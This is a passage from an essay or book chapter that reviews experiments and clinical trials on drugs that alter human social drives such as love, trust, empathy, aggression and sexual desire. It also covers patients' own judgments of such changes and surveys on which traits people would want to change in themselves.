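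SSRIs might weaken love by reducing pleasure in general. Langley and colleagues (2023) gave 66 healthy volunteers either a placebo or 20 milligrams a day of the SSRI escitalopram for at least three weeks. Those on the drug responded less to rewards and penalties in a learning task. If seeing a partner is rewarding, the drug might make that less rewarding too, along with other pleasures such as food and music.

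### Oxytocin, trust and the in-group

Researchers usually give people oxytocin as a nasal spray, and for some years it looked like the best example of a selective social drug. Kosfeld and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans*, had men play a game for money. An investor received 12 units and could send some of them to an anonymous trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever he sent, and the trustee decided how much to give back. An investor who trusted the trustee completely would send everything and risk getting nothing back.

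Of the 29 investors who had taken 24 international units of oxytocin, 13 sent everything, compared with 6 of the 29 who had taken a placebo. On average the oxytocin group sent 17 percent more. In a second version, chance rather than a trustee decided how much came back, and the spray made no difference. This comparison made the study exciting because it suggested that oxytocin acted on one social drive, making men more willing to rely on another person, without changing their general attitude to risk.

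However, the gap between the groups was only seven men, and when Nave, Camerer and McCullough reviewed the later trust experiments in 2015, they found an average effect close to zero. A Belgian research group had found that oxytocin made people far more likely to hand over a questionnaire about their sex lives in an unsealed envelope. Lane and colleagues, from the same group, twice tried and failed to repeat this.

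In the original trust experiment, investors and trustees met briefly beforehand, and supporters could still object that most of the failed experiments left this out. *A Registered Replication Study on Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck and colleagues, 2020) restored the contact and found no effect. The team, which included Ernst Fehr, one of the original authors, published its plan before collecting data and tested 677 men, which gave it more than a 95 percent chance of detecting the original effect. Generally distrustful men did seem to trust more after oxytocin when there had been no contact, but the researchers found this only by searching the data afterwards and say it needs confirming.

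*Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* (2024) lists three problems with giving oxytocin from outside the body, as the spray does. It breaks down quickly, little of it gets into the brain, and it acts on other receptors besides its own. So we can't infer much about what a better drug might do from trials of the spray, whether they fail or succeed.

Carsten De Dreu's experiments suggest that oxytocin may instead affect people's feelings for their own group. In *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Regulates Parochial Altruism* (2010), he and his colleagues divided men into small groups that competed for money. Oxytocin made the men more generous to their own group and more willing to strike first at a rival group that threatened it, but no more eager to exploit a harmless one. In a 2011 paper, Dutch men read dilemmas in which they could sacrifice one person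 to save five. After oxytocin, they were less willing to sacrifice a man with a Dutch name than one with a German or Arab name. This was mostly because oxytocin made them favour the Dutch, though there was weaker evidence that it also turned them against foreigners.

This spread is worrying because a drug meant to make people kinder would make them more partial to their own group. It agrees with the vole work, in which animals without the receptor were less choosy about their company and less hostile to strangers. Beery herself makes the comparison with human groups. But De Dreu's experiments had fewer than a hundred men each, and the trust finding came from a sample of similar size. It is reasonable to suspect an in-group effect, but it would need a replication as large as the one for trust before anyone based a policy on it.

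In another experiment, which Herissone-Kelly discusses, oxytocin made men in committed relationships stand further from an attractive female experimenter, but it didn't have this effect on single men. Perhaps a general drug could produce a selective change in this way, with the person's existing bonds determining what it affects. It would only strengthen those bonds, though, and the woman on the forum wants the reverse.

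### Feeling more with others, and feeling less

MDMA, sold as ecstasy, affects empathy more reliably than oxytocin affects trust. In *MDMA Enhances Emotional Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, Hysek and colleagues (2014) gave 32 healthy men and women 125 milligrams on one occasion and a placebo on another, and each time showed them photographs of people in emotional situations. On MDMA, the volunteers felt more for the people in the photographs but were no better at identifying their emotions. The men also shared money more generously. A pooled analysis of 118 volunteers by Kuypers and colleagues (2017) also found that MDMA increased emotional empathy without improving the ability to recognize what others feel.

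So MDMA can strengthen affective empathy without making people better at working out what others think or feel. In another task, Hysek's volunteers, especially the women, became worse at recognising fearful, angry and sad faces. A nurse on MDMA might feel warmly towards a frightened patient and fail to see that he was frightened. This is a serious side effect in a drug meant to make people kinder, because they have to notice someone's distress before they can help.

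In one laboratory game, MDMA made people more cooperative but not indiscriminately trusting. Gabay and colleagues (2019) gave 20 men 100 milligrams of the drug and had them play repeated rounds in which each player could cooperate or cheat. The men cooperated more with partners who had proved trustworthy, but not with those who kept cheating. The experiment doesn't show whether they would be as discerning outside the laboratory, such as with a charming cheat at a party.

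The common painkiller paracetamol, by contrast, appears to reduce empathy. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2016), in *From Painkiller to Empathy Killer*, gave students 1,000 milligrams or a placebo in two experiments, with 80 and 114 participants. The students read about people who had suffered injuries or losses, or imagined another student hearing painful blasts of noise, and rated the other person's pain as well as their own distress and concern. Those on paracetamol reported less empathy. They also found the noise less unpleasant when they heard it themselves, which seemed to account for part of the difference in empathy.

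This result is a problem for Bloom because the ratings that fell included concern for the other person as well as distress. In 2019, the same researchers found that paracetamol also reduced students' pleasure in other people's good fortune. A drug that dulls a person's own pain may therefore dull several feelings at once, including the shared joy that Bloom wants to keep.

Paracetamol's effects were modest and concerned ratings on paper, and most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers. Millions of people take the drug every day, and nobody has shown that it makes them treat their families worse.

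### Paying to prevent an electric shock

Molly Crockett's experiments measure something closer to a moral motive, because her volunteers have to give up money to spare a stranger pain. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), she and her colleagues studied 175 healthy people, pairing each decider with an anonymous stranger in another room. The decider repeatedly chose between fewer electric shocks with less money and more shocks with more money. The decider would receive the shocks in half the choices and the stranger would in the other half, but the decider always kept the money. The experimenters set the shocks to be painful but bearable for each person, and carried out one of the choices at the end.

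From these choices the researchers could calculate how much profit a person would give up to prevent one shock. Most people gave up more for the stranger than for themselves. Before choosing, each volunteer had swallowed a placebo, 30 milligrams of the SSRI citalopram, or 150 milligrams of levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. University College London, where the team worked, published average prices:

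| | To prevent a shock to oneself | To prevent a shock to a stranger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |
| Levodopa | 35p | 35p |

Citalopram raised the price of a stranger's pain by about two thirds, a large effect for a single pill. But it raised the price of the decider's own pain by slightly more, so it made people more averse to causing harm in general without proportionally increasing the extra weight they gave to the stranger's pain. Levodopa lowered the price of the stranger's pain by nine pence and left the price of the decider's own pain unchanged, which made people more selfish. This is perhaps the most selective change to a social drive in any of these human experiments. The researchers checked that neither drug changed how painful the shocks felt. They noted that levodopa's effects were weaker than citalopram's, so the levodopa result is in greater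 need of replication.

An earlier experiment found wider effects of citalopram. Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave about two dozen volunteers the same dose and asked them about dilemmas such as pushing one man to his death to save several others. On citalopram, the volunteers were more likely to call the harmful act wrong. They also played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. They rejected fewer unfair offers on the drug. Rejecting an offer punishes the person who made it, so a greater reluctance to harm would explain both results. But someone who won't punish cheats can also fail to protect other people from them.

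Citalopram also worked better on volunteers who already had a lot of empathy. That makes the bootstrapping problem worse, because even if a callous man agreed to take the drug, or a court made him, it might do less for him than for someone with more empathy.

### Testosterone and violent tempers

Experiments barely support testosterone's reputation for causing aggression. Geniole and colleagues (2020) combined the experiments in which people received testosterone and found an average correlation with aggression of about 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. People's natural testosterone levels predicted aggression hardly any better.

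Testosterone does seem to change how people pursue status, which can make them more generous or more punitive. Eisenegger and colleagues (2010) gave 121 women half a milligram of testosterone or a placebo and had them divide money with another player, who could reject the offer. Testosterone made the offers fairer, but women who merely believed they had taken it made less fair offers, perhaps because of its reputation for causing aggression. Dreher and colleagues (2016) gave 40 men injections and found that testosterone made them punish unfair players more and reward generous ones more. This suggests that suppressing testosterone to make someone more peaceable could also make them somewhat less generous, and it would certainly reduce their sexual desire.

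In an early study of 16 women, testosterone appeared to weaken the ability to read others' feelings. Like the oxytocin trust effect, this finding has not held up in larger studies. Nadler and colleagues (2019) found no such effect in two trials with more than 600 men in total. Those trials differed from the original in sex and dose as well as size, so the original finding might be right about women, but 16 people are weak evidence.

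The best evidence that a drug can reduce aggression comes from people with intermittent explosive disorder, who have repeated violent outbursts out of proportion to what provoked them. Coccaro, Lee and Kavoussi (2009) gave 100 patients with the disorder either a placebo or the SSRI fluoxetine (Prozac). The patients on fluoxetine became less aggressive and irritable, and 46 percent of them stopped or nearly stopped having outbursts, but more than half continued to have them.

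An experiment by Knutson and colleagues (1998) suggests how such drugs work. They gave 51 healthy volunteers a placebo or 20 milligrams a day of paroxetine, another SSRI, for four weeks. Those on the drug became less hostile and cooperated more while solving a puzzle with a partner. Their hostility fell because their unpleasant feelings in general fell, while their pleasant feelings didn't change. It is hard to know whether to call this effect selective. A man who wants to stop shouting at his wife may be glad to be less anxious as well, but the drug might also reduce the guilt that would otherwise make him apologise, which the study didn't test.

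*Moral Neuroenhancement* regards trials on violent offenders and on children with serious conduct problems as more realistic than most laboratory work. Doctors have tried methylphenidate, a stimulant used for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and lithium, a mood stabiliser. All of these treatments target reactive rather than planned aggression. The chapter notes a dispute about whether such treatment improves a person's morals or only controls his behaviour. The difference hardly matters to the people he would have hit, but it matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to keep or give up a drive, because a drug that helps a man pause before acting could leave his anger as strong as ever.

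### What a single session can't show

Nearly all the human experiments measure what people do in the few hours after one dose. A lasting motive has to persist through boredom, quarrels and temptation. Herissone-Kelly thinks that a drug that truly strengthened attachment would make it more resilient when circumstances changed. To test whether a drug does this, researchers would have to follow couples for a year or more and see who stayed devoted through an illness or a job abroad. An attached man might stand a little further from an attractive stranger for a few minutes, but plenty of unattached men might do the same out of shyness.

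Single doses are an especially poor guide to long-term use of SSRIs, because the drugs usually take weeks to affect mood and the brain adjusts to them in the meantime. Crockett's results therefore don't show that people who take citalopram for years care about strangers two thirds more than other people do.

The tasks are also narrow. A volunteer who gives up a few pounds to spare an anonymous stranger ten shocks, in a laboratory she knows is supervised, has shown some regard for that stranger. Her choice is weak evidence of what she would do for an unpleasant neighbour who needed help every week. Researchers can also detect a drug's effects on other drives only if they measure those drives, so when a study reports none, it often had no test for them. The shock experiment, for example, did not measure whether citalopram changed how much people missed their partners that evening.

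For minds that could edit themselves, the most important gap in these experiments is that researchers didn't ask the people whom levodopa had made more selfish whether they would like to stay that way. The volunteers had agreed to a temporary change, for science or a fee, and knew it would wear off by the next day. Asking them would be easy, and their answers would be some of the most direct evidence anyone could collect on whether a changed drive makes people want to keep it.

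The table shows the results for each drug. "Reliability" depends mostly on sample size and on whether other researchers have replicated the results.

| Drug | Drive | Size and reliability of the effect | Effects on other drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 blockers, in voles | Forming a pair bond | Prevent it; small groups, but found in both sexes | General dopamine blockers impair maternal care in rats; same-sex companionship seems unaffected |
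| D1 blocker, in bonded male voles | Driving off strangers | Abolished attacks in 13 males | Impairs pup retrieval in rats |
| Loss of the oxytocin receptor, in voles | Attachment | Delays the bond but doesn't prevent it; several studies | Less exclusive friendships, more tolerance of strangers, lighter pups |
| SSRIs, long-term | Romantic love | Unclear; surveys disagree and there are no trials | Less response to reward; often less sexual desire |
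| Oxytocin spray | Trust | No effect in 677 men | May favour the in-group; needs a large replication |
| MDMA | Affective empathy | Clear increase for a few hours; replicated | Poorer recognition of fear, anger and sadness |
| Paracetamol | Empathy for pain | Modest decrease; mostly one research group | Less pain of one's own, less shared pleasure |
| Citalopram, one dose | Reluctance to harm others | Up by about two thirds; one main study | Equal rise in reluctance to harm oneself; less punishment of unfairness |
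| Levodopa, one dose | Extra concern for a stranger's pain | Removed it; weaker than citalopram's effect | None found in the task |
| Testosterone | Aggression | Close to zero on average | More punishment and more generosity, depending on the situation |
| Fluoxetine | Reactive aggression | Outbursts stopped or nearly stopped in 46 percent of patients | Often less sexual desire; a related drug reduced unpleasant feelings generally |

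## What patients report after a social drive is changed

Researchers usually don't ask laboratory volunteers whether they would like to stay changed, but a few have asked patients, who live with a change for weeks or years. In Sweden, 26 men received a drug that cuts testosterone to almost nothing, and ten weeks later the researchers asked whether they wanted another dose. Fifteen said yes and nine said no.

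Few researchers have asked the question so directly. Those who treat heartbreak have mostly measured pain, and much of what we know about weakened feelings for other people comes from patients who took a drug for something else.

### Heartbreak

Anne Lantoine moved from France to Quebec ahead of most of her family, leaving her husband in Marseille to sell the house. In early 2016 she found out that he had secretly filed for divorce, and then that his mistress was living in her home. She had constant nightmares, and she panicked whenever she opened her mail or got a call from a number she didn't know. After almost a year, she joined a trial at the Douglas Institute, a psychiatric hospital in Montreal, according to Shayla Love's article in Nautilus.

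The trial used propranolol, the heart drug from the dispute about blunting guilt, but for old memories instead of new ones. Recalling a memory seems to make it briefly unstable, so that the brain has to store it again. Propranolol is meant to weaken the memory's emotion while this happens. Lonergan, Saumier and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment of adjustment disorder stemming from romantic betrayal using memory reactivation*, describe five weekly sessions of about 25 minutes, each an hour after a dose of the drug. In the first session, people wrote a page in the present tense about the most painful part of the betrayal, including physical sensations such as nausea or trembling. In each later session, they read the page aloud once.

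The 61 participants had each been in a committed relationship with someone who cheated on them or suddenly left, on average about four years earlier. The main questionnaire asked how often memories of the event intruded, how much people avoided reminders and how tense and watchful they were. Scores range from 0 to 88, and a score of 33 suggests possible post-traumatic stress disorder. The average stayed at about 51 during a four-week wait before treatment. Among the 48 people who finished treatment, it then fell from 51 to 18, and scores had hardly risen among the 35 who answered again four months later.

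That is a big improvement for people who had been suffering for years. But nobody in the trial took a placebo, so we can't tell how much of it came from the drug. The participants had also written down the worst thing that had happened to them and read it to a sympathetic listener, and they expected to get better. Pigeon, Lonergan and Rotondo, in *Impairing memory reconsolidation with propranolol in healthy and clinical samples*, combined placebo-controlled trials of the method in patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, addiction or phobia, and found a moderate average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations. The heartbreak trial's figure was 1.44, but it compares people with themselves before treatment, so it includes whatever a placebo would have done. Nautilus also mentions three placebo-controlled studies of post-traumatic stress disorder that found no benefit.

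It is also unclear whether the treatment changed anyone's love, because Lonergan and colleagues did not measure it. A person could stop having nightmares about an ex-husband and still love him. Langeslag notes that people who feel better after distraction don't necessarily love less. Lonergan and colleagues also left effects on people's other attachments for later studies.

Interviews with 13 of the participants give a better idea of what they wanted to be rid of. Lonergan's doctoral thesis, *Until “divorce” do us part* (2019), describes a woman whose knees buckled when she saw the other woman's truck at the grocery store. A man kept reliving the day after he found out, including the phone calls and crying in his office. Others couldn't block sexual images of their partner with someone else. These complaints are about memories and reminders. Some of the 13 were no longer with the partner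 who had betrayed them, but others apparently still were, and someone trying to save a marriage has good reason to want to lose the pain but keep the love.

The treatment doesn't seem to have made people indifferent to what had happened. Lonergan reports that many stayed angry throughout. In her thesis, she also reports that people's ratings of satisfaction with their personal relationships rose from about 51 to 59 out of 100 after treatment. This is only a rough check, and it had no placebo group either, but it gives no sign that a drug for the pain of one relationship harmed their other relationships.

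Lantoine gives the fullest answer on whether people wanted to keep the change. Five years later, she still felt the benefit. She compared the result to the scars on her knee and hip, which remind her of painful surgery but no longer hurt. "It's like a chronic pain you get rid of," she told Nautilus. She remembers what her husband did, and nothing she says suggests that she thinks better of him for it. She seems to have lost only the panic, whereas critics of memory treatments worry that people will lose events that help to define who they are.

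She is only one person, and a journalist is more likely to find a patient who is glad than one who gave up. Thirteen of the 61 never completed the treatment.

Alizadehgoradel, Razavi and colleagues tried a different method in *Targeting the left DLPFC and right VLPFC in unmarried romantic relationship breakup* (2024). They passed a weak electric current through the scalps of people with what they call love trauma syndrome, severe and lasting distress after a break-up. Participants had two 20-minute sessions a day for five days. The researchers randomly split the 36 participants into three groups. One received current aimed at a region on the left of the frontal cortex, another received current aimed at a region on the right, and the third received a sham treatment. Both real treatments reduced symptoms more than the sham did, and the left-sided one worked better.

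The sham group makes this trial's design stronger than the propranolol trial's, but groups of about 12 are very small, and the researchers say the results need larger trials. The treated groups also became better at managing their emotions. So the current may have helped people cope with their longing without weakening it, whereas an anti-love drug would weaken the longing itself.

For many heartbroken people, relief from the pain might be enough. Someone who asks for a pill to end her love may mostly want the pain to stop, and if it did, she might no longer care whether some love remained. The woman on the internet forum is a harder case, because taking away her distress might help her sleep but still leave her comparing every new man with her ex.

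### Men who asked for less desire

For *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse* (2020), Landgren, Malki and colleagues recruited 52 men with paedophilic disorder through a Swedish helpline for people with unwanted sexual feelings. The diagnosis requires a recurrent attraction to children who haven't reached puberty, along with distress or other bad consequences. More than half the men lived over 100 kilometres from the clinic. They received their travel costs and about $100, so they probably didn't take part for the money.

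Half of the men received injections of degarelix, a prostate cancer drug that lowers testosterone to castration levels within three days, and the other half received a placebo. The researchers scored each man's risk of abusing a child from 0 to 15 by combining his attraction to children, his preoccupation with sex, his self-control, his empathy and his own answers about what he might do. After two weeks, the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 in the degarelix group and from 7.8 to 6.6 in the placebo group.

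Nearly all the clear differences were in the two sexual parts of the score. The drug made no detectable difference to self-control or empathy, which suggests that one drive might be changed without changing the others. But the empathy measure mostly covered whether a man could work out what other people think and feel, and whether he behaved antisocially, so it would probably have missed a change in how much he felt for them.

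The researchers asked each man, among other things, how likely he was to approach a child sexually if it were easy and nobody would catch him. Scores based on answers like this fell further on the drug than on the placebo, though the difference could be due to chance. The average fall was also smaller than the five points the researchers had decided beforehand would matter clinically. The trial didn't measure actual abuse.

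The researchers also asked the men open questions about the good and bad effects of the injection. At ten weeks, they asked whether the men would like another injection to keep the effects for ten more weeks.

| What the men reported | Degarelix (26 men) | Placebo (26 men) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good effects on sexuality | 20 | 11 |
| Bad effects on sexuality | 11 | 4 |
| Bad effects on the body | 23 | 11 |
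| Relationship problems | 4 | 2 |
| No attraction to minors at ten weeks | 15 | 3 |
| Wanted another injection | 15 | 9 |
| Did not want another | 9 | 17 |

Most of the men on degarelix valued the change in their sexuality that they had come for, but 11 also disliked something the drug did to their sexuality. Degarelix reduces desire for adults as well as children. Only two of the 26 men who received it were attracted exclusively to prepubescent children, so nearly all the others had some desire they might have wanted to keep. Landgren and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was sometimes excessive and suggest giving some hormone back. Earp and colleagues' two patients kept their interest in adults, which is probably closer to what these men wanted.

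The researchers could classify only a few of the men's reasons for continuing. Of the men on degarelix, three mentioned good effects overall, two mentioned positive emotions, one mentioned his sexuality and another said the treatment was necessary. None of these categories is about protecting children. The men may still have cared about that, since the categories are broad and "necessary" could refer to it. But the reasons fit a man who wants relief at least as well as they fit Douglas's Smith, who takes his pill for the best possible moral reasons.

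Two men said they would stop because they had already got what they wanted. Two others said they would stop because of the effects on their bodies, and two because of the effects on their sexuality. Suicidal thoughts were a serious risk of the treatment. Two men on degarelix went to hospital with them, though one had reported such thoughts before he received the drug. On average, the men's quality of life did not clearly improve.

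The placebo group's answers make the 15 acceptances less impressive. Nine men on the placebo wanted another injection, and 11 reported good effects on their sexuality. So some of the enthusiasm for degarelix must have come from hope, attention or relief at having finally told someone. But the comparison may understate the drug's appeal, because nine men on the placebo gave its lack of effect as a reason to stop, and many of them might have wanted to continue if they had received degarelix.

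The men weren't told which injection they had received, but many could have guessed. Degarelix caused a reaction at the injection site in 22 of 25 men, while the placebo did so in one of 26. A man with a sore, swollen stomach might well conclude that he had the real drug and report less desire partly because of that. But testosterone did fall in the men given degarelix, and expectation is unlikely to fully explain why 15 of them said the attraction had gone, compared with three on the placebo.

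### When release depends on the answer

The Swedish men had looked for help themselves. Each used a temporary number so that he could speak freely without the doctors assessing him knowing his name. But staff were legally required to notify the authorities if they suspected that a child was at risk, which gave any man who knew this a motive to sound better than he was. One man on the placebo gave a legal matter as his reason for continuing.

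A prisoner has a much stronger motive. In May 2025 the British justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced that the government would extend drug treatment for sex offenders from a pilot in south-west England to more prisons. The treatment combines SSRIs, to reduce intrusive sexual thoughts, with drugs that lower testosterone. It was voluntary, but she said she was exploring whether it could be made mandatory. Landgren and colleagues note that some jurisdictions in the United States, Asia and Europe impose testosterone-lowering drugs as part of a sentence, and that other countries forbid this.

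Suppose a prisoner tells the doctor that he wants the drug because he is afraid of what he might do. The doctor can't tell from those words alone whether he means it or believes that taking the drug will help him with the parole board, even when the rules say it won't count. Both may be true, because a man can dread harming another child and also badly want to go home.

Imagining that everyone stopped disapproving helped to separate Bonnie's reason from those of lovers kept apart by caste, but it doesn't settle this question. Children would still suffer, so the man would still have an excellent reason to take the drug, though he might not be acting on it. We would learn more from his refusal than from his consent. A man who stays in prison longer because he won't give up his sexual desire has shown how much it means to him, whereas a man who accepts has shown only that he prefers the drug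 and release together.

We could learn more by seeing what he does once nobody can reward or punish him for it. If he goes on asking for the injections after his sentence and supervision have ended, he probably wants them for himself. If he stops, he may never have wanted them, or he may have wanted them but found they made him too tired or ill. Asking him would help, provided he could answer without consequences.

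Pressure also seems to affect how people remember their treatment. *The Treatment Needs and Experiences of Pedohebephiles*, a review covering people attracted to children in early puberty or younger, found 20 studies of what treatment was like. In one, some participants viewed their therapy negatively because it had been compulsory. In another, people complained that services tried to repress their sexuality instead of accepting it. Some had been through aversion therapy, which pairs arousal with something unpleasant, and found it very negative. Most of this concerns talking and behavioural treatments, so it doesn't show how prisoners feel about drugs. But it gives a reason to expect that a man would resent a drug forced on him even if he'd have accepted it from a helpline.

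Voluntary programmes provide little evidence about this because they often choose the most willing people. A German prevention project that treats people attracted to children assessed 1,006 applicants between 2005 and 2016. According to *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, the project excluded those whose motivation came from outside or who had too little of their own. Good results there would therefore not show that a reluctant prisoner, or a man whose wife had made him apply, would be glad afterwards.

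### Changes that nobody asked for

People usually take antidepressants to feel less miserable, but they may find that they also feel less for their families. For *Emotional side-effects of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors* (2009), the Oxford researchers Jonathan Price, Victoria Cole and Guy Goodwin interviewed people who had noticed such emotional side effects and collected posts from patients' websites. Patients described a general dulling of their emotions. Some felt detached from other people, had less sympathy for them or didn't care as much as before.

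These are unintended edits to social drives, and people disagreed about them. Some were relieved at first to care less, because worry or distress had overwhelmed them. For others the loss was a problem, and some had thought about stopping the drug or had stopped. A person who welcomed the effect during a crisis could dislike it later, when he wanted to enjoy his children again.

The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers looked for people with such effects. Patients also can't easily tell the drug's effects from those of the depression. A man has a stronger reason to blame the drug if his feelings for his wife return when he stops taking it and fade when he starts again.

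*The Off-Label Use of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors for Sexual Behavior Management*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in which some men took breaks from their SSRIs. Fifty men finished the trial, half of them in the group that took breaks. The breaks improved erections, ejaculation and sexual satisfaction, with no significant change in mental health. The men knew whether they were taking breaks, so expectation may have contributed to the improvement. A break lets someone experience being on and off the drug within a short time, but nobody seems to have used one to ask people whether they prefer their feelings for others on the drug or off it.

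John Elder Robison, an autistic American writer, experienced a change in the other direction. In 2008 he volunteered for experiments in Boston with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses magnetic pulses to alter activity in a small area of the brain. In his memoir *Switched On* (2016), he describes how he began to sense other people's emotions more strongly than he ever had. He had felt shut out of other people's feelings all his life and had hoped for this change, but he had expected most of what he was missing to be pleasant.

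Instead he found a lot of fear and unhappiness, and he began to see contempt in some of his customers. He realised that people he remembered as funny had been making fun of him. His wife had been depressed since before they married. Until then he had accepted her sadness without really feeling it, and his steadiness had suited them both. Now her depression lowered his mood too, and the marriage ended. Even so, he has said the change was good for him on the whole.

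Robison's story is one man's account, with no placebo, and the effects of this kind of stimulation are usually brief. Other things may have contributed to the divorce. But it is a believable example of how changing one social drive can damage another. The experimenters were not trying to alter his attachment to his wife. Their marriage had worked partly because he didn't share her moods, and stronger affective empathy made it harder for him to live with her. This fits Bloom's view. Robison might have done better with more compassion and no increase in shared pain, though he doesn't seem to have had that choice.

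### The edited person as judge

All of these people judged the change after it had happened, and the change may have influenced their judgment. A man who has lost his sexual desire can't feel what he is missing, and a woman who has come to care less about her sister may not be bothered by that. Their satisfaction could be a result of the change, just as Brett's contentment after impulsively taking an anti-love pill would be a result of the pill.

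The Swedish trial partly tests this worry. The men's testosterone was still at castration levels when the researchers asked them about another injection. Yet 11 of them complained at some point in the ten weeks about what the drug had done to their sexuality, and nine turned down another injection. If losing a drive always removed the wish to have it, nobody should have objected on sexual grounds. So a man can lose most of his desire and still want some of it back. He can want this without feeling desire at that moment, because he remembers enjoying it, may have a partner who misses it, and may think of it as part of a normal life.

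We should be more careful about changing drives that people rely on to judge the change. If a drug weakens a father's concern for his children, it also weakens one of his main reasons for objecting to the drug. Some of the patients whom Price and colleagues interviewed did object, which suggests that they still had enough concern to do so, or that they still believed they ought to care more. A stronger drug might remove both the concern and the belief, and its patients would then appear satisfied.

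The obvious remedy is to ask people before the change, during it, and again after it has worn off. Someone who has lived in both states has experience that others lack, but he still isn't neutral, because his old drives return when the drug wears off and influence his judgment again. His answers are most convincing when they agree. The men who wanted degarelix when they phoned the helpline, and still wanted it ten weeks later, approved of it both with their old desires and without them. If a man changed his mind each time his testosterone rose or fell, there would be no good way to decide which of his answers was right.

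Other people can also report changes in a patient. A wife may notice that her husband has stopped asking about her day before he notices it himself. She has her own interests, and might prefer a placid husband to a passionate one, so her opinion can't replace his. But most of these drives are about other people, so it is odd to study them by asking only the person who has changed. In the Swedish trial, the evidence about relationships came from the men, four of whom reported problems, and their partners might have reported more or fewer.

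Better questions would not solve the problem of who takes part. Lantoine had panic attacks, and the Swedish men feared or hated an attraction that could ruin a child's life and their own. Most of them had reasons to oppose the feeling before it was treated, so their approval afterwards shows that such people can be glad of an edit. A happily married man has no reason to join a trial of a drug against love, and a kind woman is unlikely to volunteer to become less kind. Researchers have had to find out what people like that would say by describing imaginary pills and asking who would take them.

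## Surveys of which traits people would change in themselves

### Pills for nineteen traits

*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) describes four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to improve their own traits. People rated how fundamental each of 19 traits was to who a person is, and Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the traits in order. Reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness were rated least fundamental, followed by foreign languages, maths, memory for past events, concentration, music and absent-mindedness. Self-control and creativity were in the middle. Above them were recovering from emotional upsets, relaxation, social comfort, motivation, mood and self-confidence. Empathy and kindness were rated most fundamental.

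For each trait in the first study, people could say that they would take a pill to get better at it, that they wished they were better but wouldn't take a pill, or that they had no wish to be better. The more fundamental a trait was, the more reluctant they were to take the pill. In *Improved Cores Unwanted*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson notes that few people wanted to enhance their empathy, self-confidence or self-control, while more wanted to enhance their rote memory, maths or wakefulness.

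The most common reason for refusing was fear of changing who one is at a fundamental level. According to Philosophy Etc's *Wanting to Improve (but not artificially)* (2009), this fear accounted for 40 percent of the reluctance across all the traits, and it correlated almost perfectly with how fundamental the trait was. Riis and colleagues had expected this because they thought young people would share the President's Council on Bioethics' worry about authenticity.

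Hanson concluded that people don't want to improve what they see as central to themselves. Philosophy Etc objected that someone can refuse a pill for empathy and still want to become more empathetic in some other way. The answers to the survey by Riis and colleagues support this objection, because only 25 percent of the reluctance came from people who didn't want to be better. But the researchers had deliberately picked traits they thought many people would want to improve.

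The reluctance disappeared when a slogan presented the drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it. People became more interested in improving a fundamental trait, and they no longer preferred drugs for less fundamental ones. Riis and colleagues give social comfort as an example of a fundamental trait. A shy man may feel that he is relaxed and funny underneath, so a pill that calmed him would seem to let his real self out. An advertiser could also tell the woman on the internet forum that her real self is already over her ex. If a few words can make the same drug seem like a way to be oneself, the fear of becoming someone else would do little to stop people from taking a drug they want for other reasons.

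Respondents who found an enhancement morally acceptable were also more likely to want it legal, but their moral view didn't predict whether they would take it themselves. Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Human Enhancement Technologies*, found a similar gap between what people would take and what they would allow in a survey of 5,556 Americans about implants and genetic treatments for appearance, health or productivity. About 28 percent of those who read about health or productivity said they would refuse the technology however large the benefit, but most of them didn't want to forbid it to others. Such refusals were about 9 percentage points more common when the technology enhanced a person than when it restored a lost ability, while severe side effects made a difference of only 3.5 points. None of the scenarios involved a social drive, but as in the result about slogans, people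 were readier to accept a change that seemed to give them back something of their own.

One reader of Overcoming Bias didn't want a kindness pill, for a reason that has little to do with identity. The reader had first imagined a pill that added kindness to every encounter, including those where the usual amount was already right. A pill that made people more sensitive to when kindness was appropriate sounded to the reader like "a great idea". This second pill is closer to the control over empathy that Earp, Douglas and Savulescu recommend. It is only one comment, but the people in the survey may also have imagined a pill that added kindness to every encounter.

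### Why moral traits seem so central

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) tested which parts of the mind people consider most essential to a person. In the first of five experiments, 148 Americans read about a man, Jim, who has a partial brain transplant. In one version his mind is unchanged. In the others he loses either his ability to recognise objects, his memories of his own life, his desires, or his moral conscience. The readers rated how far they agreed that he was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he couldn't recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience.

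The second experiment is closer to an edit. Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 Americans to imagine pills that permanently remove one trait and affect nothing else, and to say how much each pill would change a person, from 0 percent ("the same person as before") to 100 percent ("completely different now"). Moral traits averaged 61 percent and other personality traits 52 percent, while desires, memories and perception all came to about 40 percent. These are some of the 62 items:

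| What the pill removes | Average change to the person |
|---|---:|
| Psychopathy | 74% |
| The ability to recognise loved ones | 69% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64% |
| Being a jerk | 64% |
| Homosexuality | 58% |
| Shyness | 57% |
| Enjoyment of sex | 52% |
| Knowledge of maths | 45% |
| Enjoyment of rock music | 29% |
| The ability to recognise celebrities | 19% |

The other experiments used different stories and had similar results. In one, 118 people saw pairs of traits and chose which of the two would survive reincarnation if a person's true self did. They picked compassion in 78 percent of the pairs that included it, and intelligence in 38 percent. Moral traits also came first when people imagined a soul moving to a new body. Strohminger and Nichols think people care most about the faculties that affect social relationships. That would explain why people responded very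 differently to failing to recognise one's family and failing to recognise celebrities, even though both are the same kind of deficit.

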